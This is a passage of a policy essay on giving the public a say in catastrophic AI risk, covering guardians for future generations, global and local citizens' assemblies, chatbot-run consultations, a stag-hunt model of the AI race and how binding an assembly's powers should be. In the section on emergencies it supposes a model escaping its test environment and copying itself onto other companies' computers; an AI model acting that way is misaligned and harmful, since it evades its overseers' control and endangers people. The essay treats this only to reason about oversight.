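Several countries have gone further and created permanent bodies with legal duties to the future.

| Body | Main powers | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's Committee for the Future, from 1993 | Members of parliament study long-term issues and answer the government's reports on the future | Permanent since 2000 |
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 to 2006 | Could demand information from ministries and comment on bills, which could delay them | Parliament appointed no successor and later repealed the law behind it |
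| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, from 2008 | Could investigate complaints, take part in court cases and seek to halt serious environmental harm | Became a deputy to the general ombudsman in 2012, with weaker powers |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, from 2016 | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations, which they must follow or explain why not | Still operating |

The Welsh commissioner's most prominent dispute was over a plan to build a new road, costing more than £1 billion, to relieve traffic on the M4 motorway. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had no power to stop the road, but she argued that the plan conflicted with the country's duties to future generations. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, canceled it, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. Drakeford cited the cost and the damage to the environment, so it is hard to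 say how much Howe's objections mattered.

Hungary's ombudsman had more power to intervene. The office opposed a straw-burning power plant near the vineyards of Tokaj, a World Heritage site, and the plant was never built. Members of Israel's parliament complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work. Finland's committee has lasted the longest, but its members are ordinary politicians who answer to today's voters, so it is only a loose proxy for future generations.

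John and MacAskill infer from Hungary and Israel that offices with a veto or similar powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government. They may be right, but two cases are weak evidence. Hungary's new constitution merged several specialized ombudsmen at once, so the government wasn't necessarily singling out the one for future generations. Even a body with no power to block anything can be vulnerable. The US Office of Technology Assessment began advising Congress on technology in 1972. Congress closed it in 1995, although one analysis credits its work on synthetic fuels with helping to save about $60 billion.

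Byskov and Hyams list the Hungarian, Israeli and Welsh offices among recent experiments and describe their powers as significantly limited. Those powers were certainly too limited for AI. The offices dealt mostly with their own governments and public bodies, and none could have ordered a company in California to stop a training run. Even the Hungarian ombudsman, the most forceful of them, depended on a parliament that could change the job.

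### The United Nations declaration

Future people don't yet belong to any country, and as Thompson notes, we can infer less about them from today's borders the further ahead we look. This is a reason to put their proxy in an international body. In *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations*, Lawrence and Reder (2025) defend the idea with the all-affected principle. They argue that nearly every theory of democracy includes some version of the principle, that it supports extending the political community to future generations, and that proxies are then the way to include people who can't speak for themselves. They also use human rights to guide what international climate law should protect. Their argument requires that a proxy's participation can count as participation by the people it speaks for, which Lagerspetz denies.

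Governments have been reluctant to appoint a guardian for future generations. Thompson reported in 2010 that UN members had blocked every formal proposal for one. They came somewhat closer in September 2024, when they adopted a Declaration on Future Generations alongside a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The declaration commits them to take the interests of later generations into account, but it isn't legally binding and gives no one a vote or a veto on behalf of those generations. In it, members only took note of the secretary-general's plan to appoint a special envoy, which González-Ricoy still described as a proposal in 2025.

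In 2026 the declaration is still a set of promises. Its main follow-up and first formal review will be a high-level meeting in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2028. An envoy could ask governments what their AI plans would mean for people born in 2150, and might embarrass some of them into answering. But governments competing over AI could ignore an envoy much more easily than Welsh public bodies can ignore their commissioner.

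### Two proxies who disagree about AI

Suppose a consultation on AI appoints two proxies for people born after 2100. One urges a long delay, because a catastrophe could kill everyone or leave later generations powerless. The other urges speed, because AI could cure diseases. This proxy could also argue that AI might prevent a pandemic that would otherwise end humanity, or that a reckless developer will shape the future if careful ones wait. The proxy would need such arguments, because cures alone wouldn't justify haste on behalf of people born so late.

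Both proxies might be honest and well informed and still disagree. When representatives of welfare claimants disagree, a city can ask more claimants, but nobody can ask future people. Basic rights don't settle the matter, because both proxies are defending people's lives. Thompson's narrower mandate rules out some arguments, such as the claim that comfort would make up for losing self-government, but the proxies could still disagree about which option is more likely to preserve self-government. Most of their dispute is about what AI would do, and knowing future people's wishes wouldn't settle that.

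If the organizers appointed only one of the two proxies, their choice would decide much of the outcome. It would be fairer to appoint both, have them answer each other in public, and require them to separate their factual predictions from their claims about what future people would want. Engineers and historians could then challenge the predictions. Neither proxy should cast votes for future generations, because those votes would depend entirely on who made the appointment.

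An organizer could instruct a language model to answer as someone living in 2150, in the hope that it would be more neutral than a human proxy. But its answers would still be the guesses of living people, because a model learns from what people have already written and from whatever its developer rewards during training. Researchers also couldn't check those answers with the people being imitated, as they can when a model imitates Peruvian farmers. An AI company would have an obvious conflict of interest if it supplied the model for a dispute about its own plans. A model could still help find objections that both human proxies had missed.

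A proxy who claims to represent people born after 2100 faces another problem when warning of extinction. If humanity dies out before then, those people will never exist, so it is doubtful that they were ever owed a say.

Such a proxy can instead stop claiming to represent particular people. Thompson suggests that the proxy may need to represent something like the value of future human flourishing, which doesn't belong to any particular person. Someone can argue for humanity's survival without claiming that anyone appointed them, just as they can argue for saving a forest. A consultation should probably call this person an advocate, so that nobody mistakes their opinion for instructions from future people.

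An advocate could be useful without votes. Being able to see a company's safety evidence, publish objections and require a reply would already give the advocate more power than most people have. Thompson's temporary halt could be worth adding if a court reviewed it quickly and could end it.

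## Choosing between a global assembly, local assemblies and a mix

Organizers of a citizens' assembly have to decide how much of the world it will cover before anyone there can speak for future generations. Suppose a county of 800,000 people holds an assembly on whether companies should train AI that might kill everyone. The county contains about 0.01% of the people at risk, and nobody else could be selected. Its residents have no closer connection to the danger than anyone else. They got a say because somebody there had the money and interest to organize an assembly. An assembly drawn from the whole world avoids this problem, but no world government exists to carry out its conclusions, whereas a county assembly can at least report to a county council.

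### Which questions belong at which level

The British political theorist David Held considered a general version of this problem in *Democracy and the Global Order* (1995). He proposed three tests for moving a question from a lower level of government to a higher one: how many people it significantly affects on both sides of a border, how severely it affects them, and whether the lower level could deal with it adequately. Held wanted to leave matters with towns and countries unless they failed these tests. Applied to AI, the tests give results like these:

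| Question | Whom it affects | How severely | Could a lower level cope? | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May pupils in a town use chatbots for homework? | Pupils, parents and teachers there | Moderately | Yes, the town can set its own rules | Local |
| What help should workers get if AI replaces them? | Workers across a country | Severely | No, because towns that lose the most jobs also lose the taxes to pay for help | National |
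| What checks must a chatbot pass before companies sell it across the EU? | Users in 27 countries | Moderately, sometimes severely | Not well, because separate national rules would split the market | Regional |
| May a company train a model that could kill everyone? | Everyone alive | Fatally | No, because a company refused by one country could move to another | Global |

The last row needs qualifying. Nearly all the most advanced AI companies are in the United States or China, so if those two governments agreed to stop dangerous training, they could probably enforce the agreement without a world body. But they govern only about 21% of humanity, and the other 79% would have no part in a decision that might kill them. Held's third test mostly helps to identify who should carry out a decision, while the first two bear more directly on who should have a say in it. These are roughly the same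 people when the decision is about a town's schools, but not when it is about AI catastrophe. A worldwide assembly could therefore reasonably address its conclusions to the US and Chinese governments instead of waiting for a world government.

The second test also depends on whose estimate of the risk organizers use. It seems fairer to treat a risk as severe when many experts take it seriously than to rely on the estimate of a confident skeptic such as LeCun.

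One project can raise both local and global questions. Connected by Data reports that people at a planning workshop for the Citizens' Track wanted to involve communities in the Global South, particularly where companies are building data centers. Residents have a strong claim to decide how much of their water and electricity a data center may use, but no special right to decide whether companies should use it to train a model that endangers everyone. A town that rejected a data center because of that danger might help protect everyone else, but the company would need only one other town to accept it.

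### A global assembly that rivals could trust

In September 2024, Connected by Data, a British nonprofit that works to give communities more say over data and AI, set out five templates for worldwide deliberation on AI: an independent global assembly, a public review of AI summits and scientific reports, a series of dialogues spread around the world, an online process for pooling people's views, and adding AI questions to assemblies on other subjects. The last would presumably be the cheapest, since somebody else would already have recruited the members, but they would have to divide their time between AI and the assembly's other business.

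Soon after ChatGPT's release, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued for choosing citizens by lottery in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) add that a global assembly could help companies and countries slow down when none dares to do so alone.

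Landemore and Tang were responding to calls from within the AI industry to slow down. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Within hours, Altman agreed and made the same promise for OpenAI, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to back an international slowdown. The race continued anyway. Landemore and Tang see two nested races. American companies fear losing to each other, and they and their government also fear losing to China, which gives them all a reason to resist binding rules at home.

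Landemore and Tang think the AI race is a stag hunt, a game named after a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, and the stag would then escape. They all prefer the stag, and settle for a hare only when they stop trusting each other to stay. In AI, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead. Many people instead describe such races as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If Landemore and Tang are right, the rivals will slow down willingly once each can see that the others are doing it too.

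Whether they are right depends on how dangerous the rivals think racing is. In an example with invented payoffs, two labs can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 4 and there is no catastrophe. If only one races, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both race, each gains 3. But if either lab races, there is a risk of catastrophe, in which each lab loses 10 instead. The table gives a lab's expected payoff under two estimates of that risk.

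| | Lab thinks the risk is 10% | Lab thinks the risk is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| It races alone | 3.50 | 4.85 |
| It holds back alone | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| Both race | 1.70 | 2.87 |

The lab that puts the risk at 10% does best by copying its rival, so it is in a stag hunt. It will hold back if it is at least 84% sure that the other lab will. The lab that puts the risk at 1% does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it is in a prisoner's dilemma and would race even with proof that its rival was holding back. With these payoffs, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a perceived risk of about 6.7%.

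Amodei may well be in a stag hunt, since he estimates a 25% chance that things will go really badly. But a company or government that agrees with LeCun or the Pentagon probably isn't in one, and a single such player can spoil the agreement for everybody, because the worried labs will race too once they expect it to race. Trust is also harder to sustain with more players. If a lab had five rivals and each independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five did would be only 59%.

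So assurance can work among rivals who already fear a catastrophe. Rivals who don't would need a reason to change their estimate of the risk, or a penalty for racing. An assembly could help provide that reason by presenting the evidence to the public, but it couldn't impose a penalty.

Landemore and Tang argue that assurance requires both verification and a witness every side believes. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit might provide the verification. But the labs would hire them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so rival labs have little reason to believe their reports, and rival governments even less. As a remedy, Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both the labs and national governments.

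An assembly's members couldn't inspect a training run themselves, so they would rely on technical inspectors. They could choose the inspectors and question them in public, which would make it harder for a company to pressure the inspectors. But a body doesn't have to represent humanity to do this job. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites, and each government could believe the findings because it had sent its own inspectors. A global assembly might have more trouble earning that trust, because the American government might suspect the Chinese government of pressuring the Chinese members.

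A worldwide assembly has a better claim to help set the pace of AI development than to check compliance with it. Representation matters much more for setting the pace, because how slow is safe enough depends on how people weigh a risk to their lives against benefits they might lose.

### The case for staying local

Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that a global assembly is worth the money. Stefaan Verhulst co-founded the GovLab, a governance research group in New York, and Claudia Chwalisz founded DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies. Their main objection is that there is "no public authority with teeth" at the global level. They also find that worldwide consultations produce advice too broad to act on. The declaration of the 2021 climate assembly, for instance, included seven one-sentence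 statements, one of which called on all governments and people to affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. Verhulst and Chwalisz could find hardly any concrete effect beyond a worthwhile experience for the members.

Verhulst and Chwalisz prefer what they call AI localism, and a GovLab database lists 153 examples of it. People who live with a system know things about it that outsiders miss, and they are more likely to trust a decision they can watch and influence. Local assemblies can also report to somebody with the power to act. Verhulst and Chwalisz would spend the money on assemblies about topics such as AI in healthcare or students' use of chatbots. For European law, they suggest either an EU-wide assembly or several national ones that answer the same question.

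Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* names the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI among a growing number of efforts to channel public views into policy. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* describes a proposed national council of 100 people from across the United States who would serve for two years, after three months of briefings. They would select three "constitutions", documents of principles that guide how a model behaves, from a pool that included drafts by AI labs. But experts in government and industry would compile the briefings, so the companies would help write both the options and the material that teaches the council how to judge them.

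AI localism can do little about catastrophic risks in most places, because a city council can decide how its schools and hospitals use AI but usually has no authority over training runs. California is an important exception, because several of the leading AI companies have their headquarters there and the state can regulate them. An assembly that advised the California legislature might achieve more than one that advised the United Nations, but it would represent only about half a percent of humanity.

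The argument from local knowledge is also weaker here. A village may know better than anyone how a medical chatbot fails its patients, but extinction would be the same there as anywhere else. Trust is a better argument for local assemblies, because the Peruvian farmer who has never heard of a global assembly might well hear about a local one and could ask a neighbor what happened. Verhulst and Chwalisz want several layers of governance, including a global one, with the local ones first.

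### A fast consultation with slower ones behind it

If a catastrophe could come within a few years, there may not be time to build assemblies from the bottom up. Landemore raises this concern in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, a plan published in August 2026, a month before the essay with Tang. Given several years, Landemore would hold in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global assembly and ideally combined with local referendums. Because there may not be that much time, Landemore proposes starting with something quicker and improving on it in three tiers.

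In the first tier, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Within months, the models would turn the answers into a draft that most people could accept, with separate results for regions that disagree. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators. In the third, local and national assemblies would meet in every region, with referendums where possible, and a final global assembly could ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. Landemore would like the UN to convene the global assembly. If time ran out, the world would at least have the results of the earlier tiers.

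Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, because the people consulted might not be representative of humanity, but defends it by comparison with early democratic constitutions, which excluded women until later generations amended them. This defense works less well for a decision to go ahead with AI that might cause a catastrophe than for a document that people can amend, because the people left out of the first tier might not be alive for the third, or might no longer have the power to correct anything.

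The final document would not be legally enforceable either. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which has gained influence over decades. Governments and campaigners would cite the document, and those who ignored it might lose access to joint safety research or favorable deals on computer chips. But Hubinger's warning was about the next ten years, so decades may be too long to wait. The governments best placed to withhold chips or research are also among those racing to develop AI, so they would have to agree to penalize each other or accept penalties themselves.

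The plan is also more about what AI is for than about whether to build the most dangerous kind. Landemore accepts that leaders must protect people from extinction, but sees the purpose of AI as the larger, underlying question. Someone could tell a chatbot that AI should cure diseases and never replace teachers without saying what risk of death they would accept for the cures. Organizers of a consultation on catastrophe would have to ask people about that risk directly.

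### Asking the world through chatbots

The strongest argument for the first tier is its reach. Landemore reports that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and that Google's Gemini has more than 900 million and Meta AI about a billion. No government or broadcaster has ever been able to hold a conversation with so many people at once.

These figures add up to 2.9 billion people, or about 35% of humanity, but many people surely use more than one of the three, so the true share is lower. All three companies are American, and people in mainland China, with about 17% of humanity, mostly use Chinese services. At least 2.2 billion people, disproportionately women, are offline altogether and largely missing from the data used to develop AI systems, according to Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), written by five coalitions of campaign groups. They therefore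 couldn't answer the questions in a chatbot consultation, and the model summarizing everybody else's answers would have been developed with little data about them.

Anthropic has already tried something similar. Landemore reports that in 2025 the company used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 users of its model Claude how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. The interviews took one week and covered 159 countries and 70 languages, with an average of about 510 people per country. No human team could do that so quickly. But the participants already used Claude and chose to answer, so even a group this large can't show what everyone else thinks.

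The company's model would also have to condense the answers, which may be the more serious weakness. Landemore describes an investigation by *The Economist* that compared the apparent values of 25 leading AI models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed. Some models appeared more secular or more individualist than any society on Earth, and the models tended to reduce the world's moral diversity to a narrower range.

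That could distort a consultation even if every answer were sincere. For example, a woman might tell the chatbot that no machine should settle a dispute that belongs to her village's elders. A model that interprets answers in terms of individual rights might file this under "respect for local culture", next to requests for better translation. The draft would then omit her demand that people keep a certain kind of authority. That demand matters a great deal for permanent disempowerment, and readers of the summary would not know it was missing.

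Landemore suggests having several companies' models debate each other's drafts, so that outsiders can see which positions each took and abandoned. Researchers could also look inside the models for signs of bias. Both would help, although models that share a secular or individualist slant may make the same mistake. A simpler safeguard would be to publish participants' answers without names and let independent teams in each region write their own summaries. Participants could also check whether the draft reflected what they had told the chatbot.

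Some researchers go further and have a model simulate the public's answers instead of asking real people. This gives no one a say, and Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize it in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* as a substitute for genuine participation.

### When the companies hold the consultation

A company that consults people through its own chatbot controls the questions, the interviewer and the summary, and stands to gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the answer. Landemore appeals directly to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to run such consultations anyway, because no government is moving fast enough.

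Their record so far is mixed. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, examined consultations that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had commissioned. Landemore describes several of the best known:

- In 2022 Meta held online discussions with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about bullying in virtual reality. Two later forums, with more than 1,000 people each, covered such matters as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data.
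- In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to try out ways of gathering public views on AI. Landemore advised the program and thinks it never came close to what OpenAI could have done.
- Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas it was less biased than the standard model. Yet when Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, a small internal team had written it, with help from the model and a few outside experts.

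The companies have shown that they can run large consultations and that public input can improve a model. But as Landemore describes them, these projects asked how the companies' products should behave, not whether a company should build its next, more powerful model. This is understandable, because that question concerns a company's whole business, and an unwelcome answer would hurt it far more than one about data storage.

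An outside body could reduce the conflict of interest by writing the questions, holding the data and publishing the results, while the companies supplied only access to their users. The companies could still refuse a question, but publicly refusing to ask users whether they accept a risk of extinction would embarrass them.

### Connecting local assemblies to the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where all member states can exchange good practice and develop common approaches. The first took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026. According to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 163 countries sent delegations. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts attendance at more than 3,000. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the Dialogue "gives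 every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

Even when every country has a seat, not everyone has a say, because the delegates speak for governments, many of them unelected. The five coalitions complained that women and Indigenous peoples had too small a part, and asked the UN to help critical voices from the Global South get visas.

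The organizations behind the Citizens' Track on AI published a white paper on the opening day. They want a permanent link between public deliberation and meetings like this one. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), their proposal has three parts: communities would hold their own assemblies, global institutions would commit to engaging with the public, and "docking points" would connect the two. Citizens' Track on AI describes a docking point as a space to "hear, consider and engage with" evidence from public deliberations around the world. The campaign also wants funding for assemblies that cross borders.

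As evidence that people can take part in technical decisions, the group released a collection of more than 80 participatory projects on AI from the past five years. The projects involved over 200,000 people in more than 95 countries, which is a wide geographic range but only about one in 40,000 people worldwide.

The proposal got a sympathetic hearing on July 8, during a day of meetings at the UN's Geneva headquarters with 180 people, mostly from outside government and industry. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that participants wanted assemblies to fit local customs, give priority to the Global Majority (most of the world's people, who live outside the rich West), and tell those taking part what became of their views. They also recommended varied and local funding to protect the assemblies' independence. At another session that day, however, participants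 complained that UN-style meetings on AI had failed to show how anyone's input changed the outcome, which is a serious problem for a plan that depends on connecting assemblies to such meetings. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026) recounts that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had asked the UN beforehand to make public deliberations "feed directly into governance decisions". But the Dialogue doesn't make binding decisions. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw countries starting to agree, the last being that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

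The campaign hopes for hundreds of community assemblies before the second Dialogue in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027. At the end of July 2026, Connected by Data (2026) still had no dedicated budget for the next steps. In September, Citizens' Track on AI held workshops to design a toolkit for the assemblies, including one online and others in San Francisco and Washington.

Even with enough money, adding up the results of hundreds of assemblies would be difficult. Imagine that three assemblies of 50 people each vote on whether a dangerous training run should go ahead. Two approve it by 26 to 24, and the third rejects it by 45 to 5. If each sends only its conclusion to New York, delegates will hear that communities favor the run by two to one, even though 93 of the 150 people opposed it. Reporting the votes would fix this error, but the places would still be unrepresentative, because communities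 with an active local organization are much more likely to hold an assembly. Flexible formats help people take part in a way that suits them, but they also make the results harder to combine, because a village meeting and a group chosen by lottery don't produce comparable votes.

Community assemblies seem more useful for collecting arguments than for measuring what humanity thinks. If people in a Senegalese fishing village raise an objection that no expert has answered, the objection matters whether or not the village is representative. Community assemblies could also include people whom official lists miss. At the planning workshop, some participants disliked the word "citizen" because it can exclude immigrants and refugees, who would have as much to lose from an AI catastrophe as anyone.

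### How the options compare

| | Global assembly | Local assemblies | Chatbot consultation | All of them in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | People everywhere have a chance of selection, but very few take part | Only places where somebody organizes one | At most about a third of humanity, all of it online | The widest, if every layer goes ahead |
| Speed | Months, plus recruitment | Quick for one, slow for hundreds | Weeks | First results in months, the last in years |
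| Cost | Almost $10,000 per member in 2021 | Cheaper per meeting, but hundreds add up | Low for companies that already have the users | The highest in total |
| Independence | High if no funder sets the terms | Depends on each host | Low if AI companies control it | Depends heavily on who writes the first draft |
| Access to power | None guaranteed | Good on local matters | Straight to the companies, which can ignore it | Depends on the UN and national governments |

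Speed deserves less weight than Landemore gives it. If the risk were 10% over a decade and spread evenly, a three-year process would leave about a 3% chance that the catastrophe came first. That is a serious risk, but it arises only if companies keep building AI during the process. DemocracyNext suggests that deliberation may be a way "to slow things down just enough" for a legitimate and safe decision. A temporary pause on the most dangerous training would give the slower assemblies time to work. Somebody would have to impose the pause without consulting everyone first, but that is easier to justify than continuing the training without consulting them, because people can end a pause.

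Verhulst and Chwalisz are right that local assemblies are a better use of money than a global one for most questions about AI. But they are a poor substitute on whether to risk killing everyone, because their members would be deciding for billions of people who had no chance to take part. A sensible combination would center on an assembly chosen by worldwide lottery and use the other methods to supply it with arguments. Chatbots could gather objections from hundreds of millions of people within weeks, provided that an independent body handled the answers. Community assemblies could reach some of those who are offline. Neither would need to vote, so it would matter less that their participants were unrepresentative.

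The global assembly could then deliver its conclusions to the governments that can stop a training run, and to the UN so that other countries could press those governments for a reply. If there were money for only one layer, it should probably be the global assembly, because it is the only option in the table that comes close to giving a farmer in Peru the same chance of a seat as an engineer in San Francisco.

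## Setting the assembly's question and powers, and checking its claim to legitimacy

Someone still has to decide what question to put to an assembly chosen by worldwide lottery and what effect its answer will have. If a company asks 1,000 people from every continent how friendly its chatbot should be, it has consulted a sample of humanity, but not about the danger. If it asks them about the danger and then ignores their answer, they have had little more influence than people who answer a poll.

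### Which tasks suit a body of ordinary people

Ordinary people are well placed to decide how much risk is worth taking. Engineers can estimate the chance that a training run ends in catastrophe, but they can't tell from their technical knowledge whether a possible cure for dementia justifies a 0.1% risk of killing everyone. That depends on how people weigh the things they care about. France used an assembly in a similar way for climate policy. In 2019 and 2020, 150 people chosen by lottery worked out how the country could cut its emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. The government had set the target, and the members decided which burdens were acceptable and who should bear them.

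An assembly on AI could set a limit of 0.1% on the risk from each training run, but somebody else would have to judge whether a particular run stayed below it. Suppose three independent teams put the risk of a run at 0.005%, 0.02% and 1%. The run passes if regulators use the lowest or middle estimate, but fails if they use the highest or the average, which is about 0.34%. The assembly should therefore also decide who makes the estimates and what to do when they disagree, before anyone has produced one. It would need a limit on total risk as well, because 100 runs at 0.1% each together carry a risk of about 9.5%.

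In an emergency, officials may have to act before an assembly can meet, but the assembly can decide in advance what they may do. If a model escaped from its test environment and started copying itself onto other companies' computers, officials might have to shut down data centers within hours. They couldn't wait for 100 people in different time zones to meet through translators. A year earlier, though, the assembly could have settled who may order a shutdown, how long it may last without renewal, and whether officials may cut off a hospital that relies on the model or read private messages to trace the copies. Officials could then act quickly within limits set by the assembly rather than by themselves.

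Past emergencies give good reason to set such limits early. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) describes a "stomp reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by using emergency powers to reassert their authority. The United States adopted the Patriot Act, which allowed officials to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them, 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The paper also cites a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, even after accounting for the disasters' severity. The powers didn't necessarily cause the deaths, since governments may also use more of them when a disaster is already going badly. Still, fear of extinction could be used to justify almost any measure, and frightened people are badly placed to judge which measures are warranted.

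Afterwards, an assembly could review whether officials and companies had kept to the limits, much as a jury compares what somebody did with a rule. A newly drawn group would probably do this better than the one that wrote the limits, since its members would have no reason to defend them. Nobody can hold a review after human extinction, so reviews would have to cover near misses and training runs that happened to end safely, and treat exceeding a limit as a breach even if no harm followed.

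Specialists should work out why the model escaped, because someone would have to read computer logs and examine the model's internal workings, probably within a few days. A random draw of 100 people might well include nobody who could do either. Telling all the assembly's members what the specialists found could also help somebody exploit the same weakness before engineers fixed it. The assembly can still make rules for such investigations, for example that a company never investigates itself alone and that the investigators publish whatever they safely can by a fixed date.

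### From advice to a binding decision

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) grades how much power an organization has handed to a democratic process. The scale takes inspiration from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, where control passes from driver to car. At level 0, the company or government decides alone. At level 5, it has handed over a whole area of decisions, including when to hold assemblies and how to run them.

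The table applies levels 1 to 4 to an assembly that votes against a training run. It also includes two powers that don't have their own level: a duty to respond and a power to delay.

| Power | What happens after the assembly votes no | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
| Advice (level 1) | The company can go ahead without comment | Nobody |
| Duty to respond | The company must publish its reasons by a deadline and can then go ahead | The company, but only to reply |
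| Default (level 2) | The run is off unless the company uses a veto whose terms it fixed beforehand | The company, unless it can meet those terms |
| Power to delay | The run waits for a fixed period, such as six months | Any developer that has accepted the power or comes under a law creating it |
| Binding decision (level 3) | The run is off | The same developers, for as long as the decision lasts |
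| Automatic binding decision (level 4) | The run is off, and the assembly meets again whenever a developer plans a run above a certain size | The same developers, who can't avoid the question by not asking it |

The last column matters because a company that promises to obey an assembly binds only itself, so its rivals can carry on. A national law can bind every developer in a country, and a treaty can bind those in the countries that join. Even a level 4 assembly would therefore do little to prevent a catastrophe if only one company had agreed to obey it.

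Companies have so far given up power mostly where little was at stake. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on whether individual posts stay up, which Ovadya and colleagues rate at level 4, but the board can only advise on Meta's broader policies. Meta didn't design the board to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues rate both Meta's online forums and Anthropic's exercise with about 1,000 Americans at level 1. Anthropic used one clause from that exercise to train a model it released.

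A power can also be weaker in practice than it sounds. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French climate assembly's proposals "without filter", but later rejected some and weakened others. Facebook, now Meta, used to let users vote on some of its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of users voted. By the last vote, in 2012, that meant about 300 million people, and fewer than 700,000 took part. Tech Policy Press blames the scheme's failure on low turnout.

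To avoid this, a company has to be able to bind itself, legally or technically. A chief executive's promise may not bind a successor. A contract with heavy penalties would be harder to break, as would an arrangement that required an outside body to approve a run before a data center could start it. The proposed US council on AI constitutions relies on money instead. According to Tech Policy Press, companies that ignored the council's choices would lose access to federal contracts. That might work for a document about how chatbots behave, but it would be less effective against a company that expected a dangerous model to earn far more than the government pays.

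Ovadya and colleagues warn that if a process is unrepresentative or its members are badly informed, making the result binding can commit everyone to a bad decision. The worldwide assemblies held so far had serious problems with recruitment, so it would be reckless to let a similar body authorize a training run that might kill everyone. The assembly's approval should therefore not be enough to start a run. Letting it delay one is much safer, because a mistaken delay can end. A reasonable starting point would be a duty to respond to the assembly and a power for it to delay a run for six months, renewable once. The limit on renewals is meant to protect people dying of diseases that AI might cure, since they could be harmed by a long delay.

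### Whether a small group should define the risk

Some people object to deciding such things democratically at all. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes four meanings of "democratizing AI": letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing control over decisions about it. The dispute here is about the fourth. A company that gives away its model has democratized its use, but it still decided alone whether to build it.

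Cremer and Kemp make the best-known case for democratic control of catastrophic risks. They worked at research centers in Oxford and Cambridge that study such risks, and they criticized their own field. They think the field's most influential approach rests on three unusual beliefs: that technology should turn humans into something better, that the best future is the one with the most total well-being, and that the distant future matters overwhelmingly. Bostrom's early and influential definition of existential risk includes any failure to reach "technological maturity". Under that definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe.

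Someone who counts never building advanced AI as a catastrophe may accept a large risk of extinction to get it built, and can present that preference as a technical finding about risk. Everyone else would bear the danger without having agreed to that definition of catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp find it telling that the field recommended research on making advanced AI safe more readily than it recommended stopping or delaying it.

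Cremer and Kemp have weaker evidence that these beliefs are rare. They cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of whom were men, with a median age in the early thirties. But the survey covered one association's members rather than people who study extinction and, as Cremer and Kemp accept, a belief isn't false because mostly young men hold it. They argue that because nobody knows which moral theory is right, it is risky to let a small group with one theory choose for everybody. They want policies for reducing such risks to go through deliberative assemblies and then to a wider public for approval.

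One reply is that majorities have often been wrong. In a 1959 Swiss referendum, for example, about two-thirds of voters rejected giving women the vote in national elections. Only men could vote in the referendum, so the example also shows how a decision can go wrong when half of the people it affects have no part in it.

AI is a better example for the critics. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp called the account of how AI could cause extinction "far from complete", and objected that researchers put it ahead of dangers with more evidence, such as climate change. Those researchers' warnings look more reasonable now that people who run AI companies repeat them. A citizens' assembly held in 2015 might well have dismissed the whole subject. Small, odd groups are worth listening to because they can notice a danger long before the public does, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much of the danger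 everyone else should accept.

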